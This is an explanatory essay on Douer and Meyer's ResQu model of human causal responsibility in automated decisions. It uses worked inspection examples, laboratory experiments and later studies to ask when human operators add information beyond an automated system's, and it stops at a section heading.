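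People who don't realise that their evidence overlaps with the automation's may do worse than if they had no evidence of their own. Amin and colleagues use the term "correlation neglect" for treating a recommendation as independent of one's own information when both rest partly on the same evidence. For example, a doctor might count a test result twice, once in reaching a diagnosis and again when an AI system that used the same result agrees. In Amin and colleagues' model, a decision-maker who makes this mistake still benefits from AI advice if the overlap is small. With a moderate overlap, advice from a weak system makes decisions worse, and only a more capable system is worth consulting. With a large overlap, it is always best for either the person or the system to decide alone, depending on how capable the system is.

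Correlation neglect can also raise the human share without improving the results. Suppose the inspector who only looks at the program's photograph mistakes their impression of it for independent evidence and uses the cutoffs of −1.95 and +1.95 from the worked case. The inspector would override the program on about 5 castings in 1,000, and about three in four of those overrides would be wrong. The human share would rise from 0 to about 4%, and the score would fall from 700 points to about 694.

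Operators also rarely know exactly how good the automation is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, asked when a person without this knowledge can be sure of benefiting from an AI system's predictions. A person who knew all the relevant probabilities could benefit from any information they didn't already have. Without that knowledge, the benefit depends mainly on whether the person and the system tend to make the same errors. If their errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, and the system's predictions have some minimum association with the truth, a cautious method of combining those predictions with the person's own judgment is guaranteed to help.

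If the errors may be positively correlated, the guarantee requires the largest plausible covariance between them to be smaller than the smallest plausible covariance between the system's predictions and the truth, multiplied by the fraction of the variance in the person's predictions that is noise. The more the errors covary, the better the system or the worse the person must be. Byun and Wilder describe this as a movement towards automation. In terms of the ResQu model, people could be sure of gaining from the system mainly where they had little to add to it.

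Byun and Wilder compared predictions by people and large language models in forecasting and social science, and found that the people's errors were positively correlated with the models'. Telling the models to focus on factors others may have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it. If an operator's errors are correlated with the automation's in this way, and the operator is the less accurate of the two, an optimal share calculated by assuming uncorrelated observations will tend to be too high for the operator.

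## When the operator chooses actions better

An operator who has no evidence of their own may still improve on the automation by making a better decision with the same evidence. In signal detection terms, choosing better means using a more suitable response criterion (β) without changing sensitivity (d′), whereas knowing more raises d′.

The best policy is to reject any item whose probability of being defective is above a/(a + b), where a is the loss from a false alarm and b the loss from a miss. In the worked case these were 2 and 3, so the inspector should reject any casting that is more than 40% likely to be cracked. Suppose the program's designers thought that missing a crack was 50 times as bad as scrapping a sound casting. Their program would flag every casting with a probability above 1/51, or about 2%. The inspector and the program could then agree on the probability for every casting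 and still disagree about what to do with those between 2% and 40%.

Two parties can also set different criteria because they expect different defect rates. A program set up for a factory where half the castings are cracked will flag too many in a factory where only a tenth are. An inspector who corrects for this is using information the designers lacked, but it is about the factory rather than any particular casting. This correction changes β in the same way as a difference in values.

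### How differing criteria change the share

In the weapon example, Douer and Meyer varied the operator's and the automation's criteria at three ratios of sensitivity. When the automation was three times as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share of causal responsibility was below 10% if the criteria were similar, but 40–50% if one was more than ten times the other. When the operator was three times as sensitive as the automation, the operator's share was very high whatever the criteria, because such an operator relies on their own evidence. Differences in criteria mattered most when the automation was only 1.5 times as sensitive as the operator and neither was very accurate.

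Douer and Meyer call the result for highly sensitive automation non-intuitive. A rational operator should rely less on a machine that is much better at telling targets from non-targets, just because its designers valued the outcomes differently.

Their second experiment used a system of this kind, with the same numbers as the worked case (40% of items defective, an operator with a d′ of 1 and automation with a d′ of 2.3), except that the automation's β was 0.03 instead of 1. This is the best criterion for designers who think missing a crack is 50 times as bad as scrapping a sound casting, since 0.6/0.4 × 1/50 = 0.03.

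The program now flags all but one or two of the 400 cracked castings, along with 388 of the 600 sound ones. In total, it flags 79% of the castings. Only about half of those are cracked, compared with 82% of flagged castings before. An unflagged casting has a 0.7% chance of being cracked.

With these probabilities, the inspector's best criterion is 0.65 after a flag and about 95 otherwise, which correspond to cutoffs of −0.43 and 4.55. An inspector working alone would use a cutoff of 0, so a flag makes the inspector only slightly more willing to reject. Without a flag, the inspector should pass almost every casting, because 4.55 is about four standard deviations above the average for cracked castings.

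| Per 1,000 castings | Inspector rejects | Inspector passes |
|---|---|---|
| Program flags | 512 | 274 |
| Program does not flag | 0 | 214 |

H(X) is 1.00 bits and H(X|Y) is 0.73 bits, so the optimal share is 73% instead of 12%. The students who used this system had an average measured share of 85%. A program that erred equally far in the other direction, with a β of 33, would flag only 14% of the castings and give the inspector a share of 76%.

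The inspector overrides the program on 274 castings, compared with 16 when the criteria matched. About three in four of the 274 overrides are right, and they raise the score from 220 points to 419. But the same inspector would score 707 points with the program whose criterion suited the payoffs, so the factory is much worse off in the case where the inspector has the larger share of causal responsibility.

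The share increases partly because the flags have become less informative. With a β of 1, learning whether the program flagged a casting removes 0.44 bits of uncertainty about whether it is cracked. With a β of 0.03, it removes only 0.17 bits, because the flagged castings now range from 2% likely to be cracked to almost certainly cracked, and the inspector can't tell which are which. Douer and Meyer calculate that the best joint sensitivity falls from 2.3 to 1.4, well below the program's own. So the inspector relies less on the program because its criterion reflects different values and because such an extreme criterion hides most of what the program has measured.

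The operator's share also rises when the operator's values are worse. Suppose the program uses the factory's values, with a β of 1, while the inspector thinks missing a crack is 50 times as bad as scrapping a sound casting. The inspector will reject 923 of 1,000 castings and have a share of 83%. By the factory's values, this loses 51 points, whereas following the program would have earned 700.

Whether an operator chooses better therefore depends on whose values one uses to judge the outcomes. Douer and Meyer note that the payoffs can reflect the values of the operator, the designers or the organisation that deploys the system. Their model calculates what follows when these values differ, but it doesn't determine which are right.

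### Taking away the hammer

In all these calculations, the inspector can make a private observation by tapping the castings. The operator also has a private observation in Douer and Meyer's weapon example and in their experiments. We have to remove that observation to find out whether choosing actions better is a separate way to gain a share of causal responsibility.

Suppose the inspector sees only the flags from the program with a β of 0.03, and still thinks that it flags far too many castings. A flagged casting is 51% likely to be cracked, which is above the inspector's 40% threshold, and the probability for an unflagged one is well below it. The inspector should therefore follow every recommendation, so the inspector's share of causal responsibility is 0. The inspector's values are better than the designers', but they don't change any of the inspector's decisions.

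If the inspector's threshold were above 51%, the best policy would be to pass every casting. This would change the outcome for 786 castings in 1,000, but the inspector's share would be undefined. The only other fixed responses to a yes-or-no recommendation are to reject every casting or to reverse every recommendation, and neither gives the inspector a share above 0.

Douer and Meyer come close to this result when they discuss an operator in an isolated room who presses a button to authorise firing a weapon each time a light goes on. They conclude that this operator's responsibility is insignificant because the operator has "no additional self-information". They don't ask whether having better values than the designers would make the operator more responsible. According to their formula, it wouldn't as long as the light determines what the operator does.

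### A better rule for the same data

The crudeness of the flags might explain this result, so suppose the program also displays the probability it has calculated for each casting. The inspector, still without a hammer, ignores the flags and rejects every casting with a probability above 40%. This changes the outcome for 361 castings in 1,000. The inspector is right about 313 of them, and the score rises from 220 points to 700.

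The general formula still gives this inspector a share of 0, because the inspector's action is a fixed function of the displayed probability, which is part of the automation's analysis. The short form, which uses only the recommendation, gives a share of 80%, because knowing only that a casting was flagged isn't enough to tell whether the inspector will reject it.

The table compares four inspectors who work with the same badly set program. Each makes the best use of the information listed, given the factory's payoffs.

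| What the inspector uses | Points per 1,000 castings | Outcomes changed | Share (general formula) | Share (short form) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags only | 220 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Flags and hammer | 419 | 274 | 69% | 73% |
| Program's probability only | 700 | 361 | 0% | 80% |
| Program's probability and hammer | 748 | 365 | 22% | 80% |

The inspector with the highest share under the general formula scores far fewer points than the one who uses only the program's probability and has no share. When an inspector with a hammer can also see the program's probabilities, the score rises by 329 points and the share falls from 69% to 22%. The share would be 22% whatever criterion the program used for its flags, because an inspector who can see the probabilities doesn't need the flags.

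The short form doesn't solve the problem. It gives an 80% share to both inspectors who use the probabilities, although only one of them has evidence of their own. In the third row, it credits the inspector with information that came entirely from the program.

These figures conflict with how Douer and Meyer interpret a share of 0 in their 2023 paper. They write that the human then made no meaningful contribution, because "the same outcomes would be achieved without human involvement". More than a third of the outcomes would be different without the inspector who applies a better cutoff to the program's probabilities, so their reasoning holds for the inspector who follows the flags but not for this one.

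This follows from the formulas, and it may not have been published before as a point about the ResQu model. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025) discuss information-theoretic measures of human responsibility alongside other formal methods in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, but their objection is that such methods take too much computation to use beyond simple cases.

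The general problem is well known, however. Conditional mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another once a third is known. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) point out in *Quantifying causal influences* that it is 0 when a cause merely copies the third variable, even if the cause has a strong effect. When the operator has the final say, the numerator of the human share is a quantity of this kind. It measures how much the operator's choice reveals about the outcome beyond what the automation's data already shows, so it is 0 for an inspector who applies a fixed rule to that data.

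Janzing and colleagues propose conditions that a measure of causal strength should meet. Under those conditions, the influence of the operator's choice would equal the whole uncertainty about the outcome, H(Z), whenever that choice alone determines the outcome. The inspector whose better cutoff improves the automation's decisions would then get the same full credit as an operator who only passes them on by pressing a button whenever a light goes on.

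Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, distinguish how much knowing a source helps to predict a result from how much changing the source would alter the result. They compared the two in cellular automata, rows of cells that update by a fixed rule according to their neighbours' states. Where the cells repeat a regular pattern, a cell's past is almost enough to predict its future, so knowing its neighbour's state adds almost nothing, even though changing that state would change the cell. Similarly, an inspector who follows a consistent rule is predictable but still affects the result.

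The zero is defensible because a fixed cutoff could go into the program, and the factory could then do without the inspector at no loss. If a "unique" contribution means one that nobody could compute from the automation's data, this inspector makes none. The inspector made the useful decision, setting the cutoff at 40%, once, not 1,000 times. The ResQu model measures variation from case to case, so it isn't suited to a one-time decision. But until someone changes the program, the factory's results still depend on the inspector.

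### Counting the outcomes that change

A simpler measure is how often the final action differs from what the automation alone would have done. This is 36% for the inspector with the better cutoff and 0% for the operator who presses the button. With the original program, whose criterion suited the payoffs, it is 1.6% for an inspector with a hammer.

This measure compares what happened with an alternative, as several existing measures of responsibility do. George and colleagues, who study vehicles and robots moving among people, compare an agent's action with the move others would normally expect of it, and calculate how much the action reduces the options of someone nearby. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) compares two ways of making decisions and defines the blameworthiness of choosing one over the other as the amount by which that choice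 raises the probability of a bad outcome. The badly set program makes 389 wrong decisions per 1,000 castings on its own, and the inspector with the better cutoff makes 125. Letting the program decide alone when that inspector is available would therefore have a blameworthiness of 0.26.

Counting changed outcomes also has weaknesses. A harmful override counts as much as a useful one, so an inspector who tossed a coin would score about 50%. The count also leaves out what operators contribute when they agree with the automation. The inspector who always knows whether a casting is cracked does not need the program and has a share of 55%, but would differ from the original program on only 12.5% of castings.

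The change in the score is more useful for deciding whether to keep an operator. The inspector with a hammer adds 7 points to the original program and 199 to the badly set one, while the inspector with the better cutoff adds 480. Unlike the human share or a count of changed outcomes, these figures depend on accepting the factory's values.

### What the "or" in the claim can mean

The inspector with the better cutoff chooses actions better than the program but has a share of 0. This is consistent with Douer and Meyer's claim that an operator needs to make a unique contribution to have a significant share, since they don't claim that a unique contribution is enough. But their two examples of such a contribution are independent information "or" better choice of action, which suggests that better choice could be enough without independent information. Their general formula rules this out if the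 operator applies a fixed rule to the automation's data. Better choice can only change how much effect the operator's independent information has, as it does when the share rises from 12% to 73%.

That information can be about what a casting is for, rather than whether it is cracked. Suppose half the castings are for brakes, where b is 40, and the program has no record of which ones. An inspector without a hammer reads the program's probability for each casting and rejects ordinary castings above 40% and brake castings above about 5%. This inspector has no more information about cracks than the program does, but has a share of 27% under the general formula, because whether a casting between 5% and 40% is rejected depends on its use. A doctor who reads the same test results as a diagnostic system, but knows which patients would rather live with a disease than have surgery, is in a similar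 position.

In such cases, the operator chooses better because they know more than the program about what is at stake in each decision. If a designer added the destination of each casting to the program's data, the inspector's share would fall to 0, even if the program never used that information and the inspector kept making the same decisions.

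## What operators actually contribute in experiments

The optimal shares so far are for an operator who knows how accurate the automation is and weights its advice correctly. To find out how close real people come to this, Douer and Meyer ran two laboratory experiments and calculated measured shares from participants' decisions.

### Sorting rectangles

In the first experiment, 60 students at Tel Aviv University acted as quality inspectors. Each item was a rectangle on a screen. Defective items were longer on average than intact ones, but the two ranges of length overlapped. Douer and Meyer varied the overlap so that half the students had a sensitivity (d′) of 1 and the other half 2.3. A program also classified each item, and a small square at the top of the screen turned red for defective or green for intact. The student accepted or rejected the item and immediately learned whether the decision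 was correct. The defect rate and the points were the same as in the worked case, and a higher score improved a student's chance of winning a cash prize.

Every student worked with two programs, with sensitivities of 1 and 2.3, for 100 trials each. Douer and Meyer told the students that the first 50 trials were mainly for practice and that their score in the second 50 would count. The order of the two programs did not significantly affect the measured share.

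| Students' d′ | Program's d′ | Optimal share | Measured share | Observed joint d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 2.6 |

The measured shares changed in the direction the model predicts. Both groups had a smaller share with the more accurate program, and the program's sensitivity had a much larger effect than the students' own. Three of the four averages were within 13 percentage points of the optimal share. In the fourth case, the less accurate students using the more accurate program had an average share of 46%, compared with an optimal share of 12%.

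The second experiment tested 30 students, all with a sensitivity of 1, and two programs, each with a sensitivity of 2.3. One program had a response criterion (β) of 1, which suited the students' payoffs. The other had a β of 0.03 and so flagged almost four items in five. With the first program, the measured share was 43% and the optimal share was again 12%, which replicated the large gap in the first experiment. With the second, the measured share was 85% and the optimal share was 73%. As the model predicts, students relied much less on an accurate program when its criterion reflected values different from their own.

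Douer and Meyer report a correlation of 0.98 between the optimal and measured shares in these six conditions. The model therefore ranks the conditions well, but a high correlation doesn't mean that the optimal shares are close to the measured ones. A straight line fitted to the six pairs has a slope of 0.58 and an intercept of 37%, so the measured shares varied only a little more than half as much as the optimal ones. If the line held for smaller optimal shares, an operator whose optimal share was zero would have a measured share of over a third.

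### Why the less accurate students had a share of 46%

With the accurate program and a β of 1, a student with a sensitivity of 1 should have used cutoffs of −1.95 after a red square and +1.95 after a green one. The students in the second experiment used cutoffs of about −1 and +1. They therefore accepted a flagged item if its length was among roughly the shortest 31% for intact items, rather than only the shortest 7%. They were also too ready to reject long items that the program had classified as intact.

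The two cutoffs were the same distance apart in the first experiment, and in both experiments the students reached a joint sensitivity of only 2.0 with this program, compared with 2.3 for the program alone. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and respond only to the colour of the square. In the other three conditions of the first experiment, the joint sensitivity was higher than the program's own.

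Douer and Meyer conclude that the less accurate students overestimated their own ability relative to the program's. But they infer this from the students' cutoffs, which would also be too close together if the students trusted the program too little. The less accurate students had some awareness of their weakness, since they rated their own ability lower than the more accurate students rated theirs.

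Some of the shortfall in joint sensitivity may also come from students misjudging the rectangles' lengths. The overlap in lengths sets an upper limit on a student's sensitivity, and anyone who misjudges lengths will fall below it. Douer and Meyer could not observe how well the students judged rectangles without help, because they always had a program. Misjudgement might explain why the more accurate students reached only 2.1 with the weaker program, when the rectangles alone allowed 2.3, but it can't explain the 2.0 with the accurate program, because following the coloured square requires no judgement of length.

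The students made a different mistake with the program that flagged too much, relying too little on its green squares. After a red square they used a cutoff of −0.1, close to the best value of about −0.4. After a green square they used 0.6, when the best value was about 4.6. A green square from this program was right more than 99% of the time, so students should have accepted almost every item that had one. A calculation from their average cutoffs suggests that, for every 1,000 items, they would reject about 30 of the 214 with a green square, and that 29 of those 30 would be intact. Inexperience may be part of the reason, because each student saw only about 20 green squares from this program, too few to distinguish a source that is wrong once in 150 times from one that is wrong once in 20.

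### A larger share with a lower score

Douer and Meyer's experiments let us compare how much operators contributed with how much they helped. The scores in the next table are calculated by applying the experiment's payoffs to an operator with a sensitivity of 1 and a program with a sensitivity of 2.3. Douer and Meyer do not report these scores.

| Points per 1,000 items | Program with β = 1 | Program with β = 0.03 |
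|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 700 | 220 |
| With an optimal operator | 707 | 419 |
| With the students' average cutoffs | 652 | 345 |
| Optimal share | 12% | 73% |
| Measured share | 43% | 85% |

With the first program, an operator with cutoffs of −1 and +1 overrides 97 recommendations in 1,000, while the optimal number is 16. Only about two in five of these overrides are right, so the operator loses 48 points and the factory would be better off without the operator. The operator's share of causal responsibility at those cutoffs is about 46.5%, which is close to what Douer and Meyer measured and almost four times the optimal share.

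With the second program, the students' cutoffs raise the score by 125 points, while an optimal operator would raise it by 199. The students had the larger share of responsibility in the condition where they were useful, but a manager could not tell from a share of 43% or 85% alone whether to keep them.

The students' real scores were probably lower than the table suggests, because average cutoffs describe a group only roughly. For the program with a β of 0.03, the average cutoffs would give a share of 91%, but the measured share was 85%. With the best criterion, the observed joint sensitivities of 2.0 with the first program and 1.0 with the second allow at most about 619 and 260 points. This leads to the same conclusion, that the students made the first program's results worse and could still improve on the second's.

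An operator can have a substantial share of causal responsibility without any skill. Suppose a program recommends rejecting half of all items, and the operator reverses one recommendation in ten, chosen at random. The operator's actions have an entropy of 1 bit, and 0.47 bits remain once the recommendation is known, so the operator's share is 47%.

The share is also 47% if this operator works with the first program in the table, which flags 42.5% of items. The score falls from 700 points to about 520 because seven in eight reversals are wrong. An operator with cutoffs of −1 and +1 has almost the same share and scores 652. The entropy ratio can't distinguish the two operators because it depends only on how well the recommendations predict the actions, not on whether the actions suit the items.

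Defenders of the ResQu model can reply that the optimal share assumes the operator uses the automation rationally. A rational operator overrides a recommendation only when doing so raises the expected payoff, so random reversals never contribute to an optimal share. This is a good reply when a designer uses the optimal share to decide what role a person could have in a system.

Douer and Meyer define the measured share as the observed average share of "unique human contribution to the outcomes", and they suggest that it may be the best predictor of how an average person behaves with a system. But randomly reversing a recommendation counts towards this share as much as a well-judged override does. This is reasonable as a statement about causes, because a person who reverses recommendations at random does change what happens and helps to cause the bad results, but it would be a mistake to treat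 the 47% as evidence of meaningful control.

An operator's optimal share of causal responsibility does not show how much the operator improves the score. In the first experiment, an optimal operator with a sensitivity of 1, working with an equally sensitive program, would have a share of 69% and raise the program's score by 122 points per 1,000 items. If both had a sensitivity of 2.3, the operator's share would be only 47%, but the score would rise by 138 points. The more sensitive program already scores 700 points alone, which leaves less room for improvement, but its operator's evidence is good enough to correct many of the remaining errors. Anyone using the model to justify an operator's role should therefore calculate the change in payoff as well as the share.

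### Why people adjust too little

Experiments on alarms and other decision aids have often found that people move their cutoffs in the right direction but not far enough, possibly because they don't know how accurate the aid is. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) reports three experiments in which people were told the aid's accuracy. Just over 110 adults in total judged whether images contained more orange or more blue dots. An automated aid with a sensitivity of 3 gave its judgement first, and the instructions said it was correct 93% of the time.

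The aid raised participants' sensitivity by about half a unit in each experiment. On average, they still did worse than if the more sensitive of the two, participant or aid, had made every decision, although in the third experiment this difference fell just short of the researchers' standard of evidence. Adding a number for the strength of the aid's evidence to the colour it displayed made no detectable difference, though in principle participants could have used the number to identify which of the aid's judgements were most likely to be wrong.

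Bartlett and McCarley compared the results with seven models of how a person might combine their own judgement with an aid's. Participants' sensitivity was closest to the predictions of probability matching. A person using this strategy follows an aid that is 93% accurate on a random 93% of trials and decides alone on the rest. This is a poor strategy for someone less accurate than the aid, because when they decide alone they replace a better judgement with a worse one. But participants did not seem to be using exactly this strategy, since their decisions depended much less on the aid's recommendations than it predicts.

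Participants may have been mixing strategies. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) reports two experiments in which people classified numerical readings with an aid's help, at two levels of difficulty. The analysis compared a "sluggish" operator, who always moves the cutoff but by too little, with one who defers to the aid on some trials. In the best-fitting model, people choose at random between these strategies on each trial. An average cutoff of −1 or +1 might therefore combine some trials on which a student ignored the rectangle with others on which the program hardly influenced the decision.

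An experiment by Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), reported in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, casts doubt on overconfidence, the explanation that Douer and Meyer favour. Eighty students did a similar inspection task, first alone, with a sensitivity of about 1.8. Half then worked with an alarm system that had a sensitivity of 2.6, and the others with one that had a sensitivity of 1.05. Within each group, half the students learned after every decision whether they had been right.

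Without this feedback, students with the better alarm reached a joint sensitivity of 2.0, not significantly better than they achieved alone. With feedback they reached 2.5, still slightly below the alarm's own sensitivity. Students with the poor alarm followed it too much, and their joint sensitivity fell to 1.6 with or without feedback. General overconfidence would not explain why they relied on the poor alarm, because overconfident students should have ignored it.

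Wiczorek and Meyer also asked students how confident they were in their own decisions and how much they trusted the alarm. Trust predicted how much students relied on the alarm when it was silent and how well they performed with it, but confidence predicted neither. Wiczorek and Meyer concluded that overconfidence was probably not the main problem, and suggested that people think of working with an aid as teamwork. Someone inspecting items with an assistant's help may feel obliged to take some of the assistant's advice and to contribute something themselves, however good or bad the assistant is.

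This account fits Douer and Meyer's results fairly well. Students who felt they should contribute something would override even a program that hardly needed them, raising their share from the optimal 12% to the measured level of over 40%. It is less clear why feedback helped Wiczorek and Meyer's students so much, since Douer and Meyer's students also had feedback on every trial but stayed well below the accurate program's sensitivity. Wiczorek and Meyer's students started with better evidence of their own and had 280 trials with the alarm rather than 100, so they had more chance to learn when to follow it.

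Learning may also be harder when the automation's quality keeps changing. In the experiments in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people classified shapes with reliable help, unreliable help or no help. When they worked under one condition at a time, valid advice made their processing more efficient, especially in difficult tasks. The gain was less apparent when the three conditions came in random order.

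In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found stronger evidence for overconfidence by measuring it from behaviour. Participants in their online experiment judged whether statements were true or false. They saw an AI model's estimate of the probability that each statement was true and could search the web, which the model couldn't. When the AI's estimate was below 33% or above 69%, participants would have been right more often if they had followed it.

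To find out why they didn't, Agarwal and colleagues also asked people to judge statements without seeing the AI's individual estimates, which showed how informative people's own evidence was. The researchers then compared how much each source should have influenced the final judgement with how much it did. Participants gave the AI's estimates about the right weight but gave their own evidence too much. For example, 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true.

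The calculation assumes that everyone combines the two sources by the same rule. Agarwal and colleagues also acknowledge that earlier research concluded the opposite, that people have too little confidence in the AI. Their result can still be consistent with Wiczorek and Meyer's, because someone can give a modest answer to a general question about confidence and still put too much weight on the particular evidence in front of them.

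These explanations call for different remedies. If operators overrate their own evidence, they need to learn how often it misleads them, and praising the automation's accuracy will do little. If they override good automation because they feel obliged to take part, the organisation needs to change how it divides the work. Wiczorek and Meyer recommend that people and decision aids work together only when they use different evidence or reach their decisions in different ways. Otherwise, they recommend that whichever is more sensitive do the task alone. This advice is close to Douer and Meyer's claim about unique contributions, but Wiczorek and Meyer based it on how badly they saw people combine advice with their own judgement.

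### How the operator's role affects the contribution

If people contribute because they believe the job requires it, describing the job differently should change how much they contribute. Wiczorek and Meyer suggested investigating this. In Saad and Meyer's experiment with 400 participants, people contributed less as supervisors of the automation than when it advised them, which fits the prediction.

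Whether a smaller contribution is an improvement depends on the automation. The calculated scores suggest that students working with the program that suited their payoffs would have done better by intervening less. A supervisory role might have helped them by discouraging overrides, but with the program that flagged too many items, it might have discouraged overrides that the factory needed. A designer who changes the operator's role to prevent unnecessary interventions therefore needs some assurance that the automation's criterion is right.

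Operators may also react to having little influence in ways that no description of their role anticipates. Douer and Meyer warn that people who feel, correctly, that they have no significant effect on the results may interfere more than necessary to be involved. Others may lose motivation and fail to act when they should. Interfering too much would raise the measured share of responsibility above the optimal share, and failing to act would lower it. Either could reduce the system's performance, and Douer and Meyer note that with advanced weapons the consequences could be fatal.

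Their own experiments can't show how common these reactions are at work. The participants were students, mostly in engineering, who spent a short time on a simple task and learned at once whether each decision was right. Professional operators have more training and experience, which should help them use automation well. But many seldom find out whether an override was correct, and Wiczorek and Meyer's students used a good alarm much less well without such feedback.

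An organisation may still have a reason to let people intervene when their interventions make decisions less accurate, because people may be more willing to accept an algorithm they can adjust. According to Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024), the economists Sele and Chugunova asked 292 students at ETH, a technical university in Switzerland, to predict other people's performance in a maths test from short profiles, with help available from an algorithm or from other people. Sele and Chugunova report in *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2022) that 66% preferred the algorithm to equally accurate human advice when they had to delegate the decision completely. The share rose by 7 percentage points when they could monitor and adjust the recommendations. The students changed the algorithm's recommendations less than those from other people, but letting them intervene still made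 the predictions less accurate.

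## Whether people add anything to current AI systems

Douer and Meyer knew how much the students in their laboratory could tell from the rectangles, because Douer and Meyer had drawn the rectangles. Nobody has a comparable record of what a doctor notices about a patient. A doctor who disagrees with a risk score may have learned something by talking to the patient or may just be inconsistent, and the doctor's measured share of causal responsibility could be the same in either case.

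Comparing the doctor's accuracy with the score's doesn't show whether the doctor adds anything. The doctor may know something that the score leaves out, even if the score is more accurate overall. A fairly accurate person may also have no information beyond what the automation uses, like the inspector who looks again at the same photograph the program used.

### Comparing cases that look identical to the algorithm

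Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test for private information that doesn't require knowing what the information is. If a person has none, or has some but can't make use of it, then

P(outcome | data, human judgement) = P(outcome | data).

In other words, once we know everything in the algorithm's data, the person's judgement no longer helps to predict what happens.

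Suppose two patients have identical data, but a doctor admits one to hospital and sends the other home. If the doctor treated them differently only by chance, swapping the two decisions would be as likely to correct errors as to create them. The test therefore pairs cases whose data are identical, or as similar as possible, and gives each pair a 50% chance of having its human judgements swapped. It then counts the errors in the shuffled record and repeats the procedure many times. If shuffled records almost never have as few errors as the real one, the person was telling apart cases that look the same in the algorithm's data.

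Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract. Guidelines recommend assessing these patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine characteristics, including pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. The score doesn't include whether the patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse, but a physician can ask the patient about them.

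The researchers treated each admission as a prediction that the patient would need an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or would die within 30 days. Patients whom the physician discharged but who returned to hospital within 30 days also counted as needing admission. By this standard, about 42% of patients needed admission. The table compares the physicians with two simple rules based on the score.

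| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients the physicians chose | 86% | 99% | 76% | 55% |
| Patients with a score above 1 | 80% | 98% | 67% | 60% |
| Patients with a score above 7 | 40% | 73% | 16% | 79% |

The physicians have the lowest accuracy, mostly because of their response criterion. The sensitivity (d′), calculated from these rounded rates, is about 1.6 in all three rows. The physicians admitted patients on weak evidence, presumably because sending home someone with a serious bleed is much worse than keeping someone in hospital overnight unnecessarily. Following the most accurate rule would mean sending home more than a quarter of the patients who needed admission.

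Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical characteristics, swapping the physicians' decisions within each pair would not have changed the number of errors in 956 pairs, because both patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. The swap would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in only 2. Fewer than one in a thousand shuffled records matched the physicians' real performance. The physicians therefore had useful information that no algorithm could have extracted from the nine characteristics.

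This conclusion holds however one weighs misses against false alarms, because in each of the 42 pairs an exchange would turn a hit and a correct discharge into a miss and a false alarm.

Physicians may know only a little extra, even if the evidence that they know something extra is strong. When the researchers paired almost all the patients, swapping the physicians' decisions within pairs would have added errors in 66 pairs and removed them in 4, although about 15% of the pairs were no longer exact matches. In those 70 pairs, the physicians made 8 errors, whereas assigning the same decisions at random within each pair would have produced about 70. The difference of about 62 errors is less than 2% of the number of patients. Physicians might have revealed more of what they knew if they had admitted fewer people, because admitting nearly everyone leaves little room to distinguish between patients.

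Whether information is private also depends on what data the AI system has. A system that could read a note about blood thinners would already have part of what the physicians learned by asking. A hospital that gives its system access to more records would have to repeat the test.

Alur and colleagues point out that the test doesn't account for decisions that affect the outcome. For example, if admitting a patient prevented a serious bleed, the admission would appear in the data as a false alarm. This was less of a problem here because a different specialist usually decided whether an admitted patient needed an urgent procedure.

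### What the test adds to the human share

The same reasoning can separate two things that the human share combines. If X is the operator's action, Y the automation's recommendation and T the true state of the item, then

H(X|Y) = I(X;T|Y) + H(X|Y,T).

The left-hand side is the numerator in the short form of the human share. On the right, the conditional mutual information I(X;T|Y) measures how much information the action gives about the item beyond what the recommendation gives. The last term is variation in the operator's actions unrelated to whether the item is defective.

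With the accurate program whose criterion suits the payoffs, an inspector who uses the students' average cutoffs has about the same human share as an operator who reverses one recommendation in ten at random. About 0.04 of the 0.46 bits in the numerator of the inspector's share are information about the castings, compared with none for the operator. With enough data, the test for private information would therefore distinguish them.

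### Cases that no model can tell apart

Pairing identical cases is practical with nine simple characteristics but not with X-rays, because no two images are the same. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) instead looks for groups of cases that are indistinguishable to a whole class of models. Within such a group, the covariance between the outcome and the prediction of any model in the class is close to zero. The models can show that a patient belongs to the group and how common the disease is there, but they give little information about which members have it. The question is then whether a human's judgement still varies with the outcome inside the group.

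For example, suppose half the patients in one group have a partly collapsed lung. A model that can't tell these patients apart should give each a probability of 50%, for a mean squared error of 0.25. Suppose a radiologist correctly judges 70% of the patients with the condition and 70% of those without it. Predicting 70% when the radiologist says yes and 30% when the radiologist says no lowers the error to 0.21. Alur and colleagues prove that the improvement over any model in the class is at least four times the square of the covariance between judgement and outcome, minus a small allowance for groups that aren't perfectly indistinguishable. In this example the covariance is 0.1, which gives an improvement of 0.04.

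In their experiments, people were no more accurate than the algorithms on average, but human judgement could improve the predictions for some groups. In one X-ray task, these groups made up nearly 30% of the patients, and the method could identify them before anyone knew the outcome. Human judgement also added a substantial amount when several models agreed. Models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

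A radiologist may succeed within such a group by knowing something that isn't in the image, or by interpreting the image in a way that no model in the class can. Only knowledge from outside the image is independent information in Douer and Meyer's sense. If a radiologist interpreted the same image better than the program, but always by the same rule, the general ResQu formula would give the radiologist a share of 0, as it does for the inspector who applies a better cutoff to the program's probabilities. An advantage in interpretation is also likely to disappear when someone builds a better model, but no model can use a symptom that the patient mentions only to the doctor until someone records it.

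### Information that changes a decision

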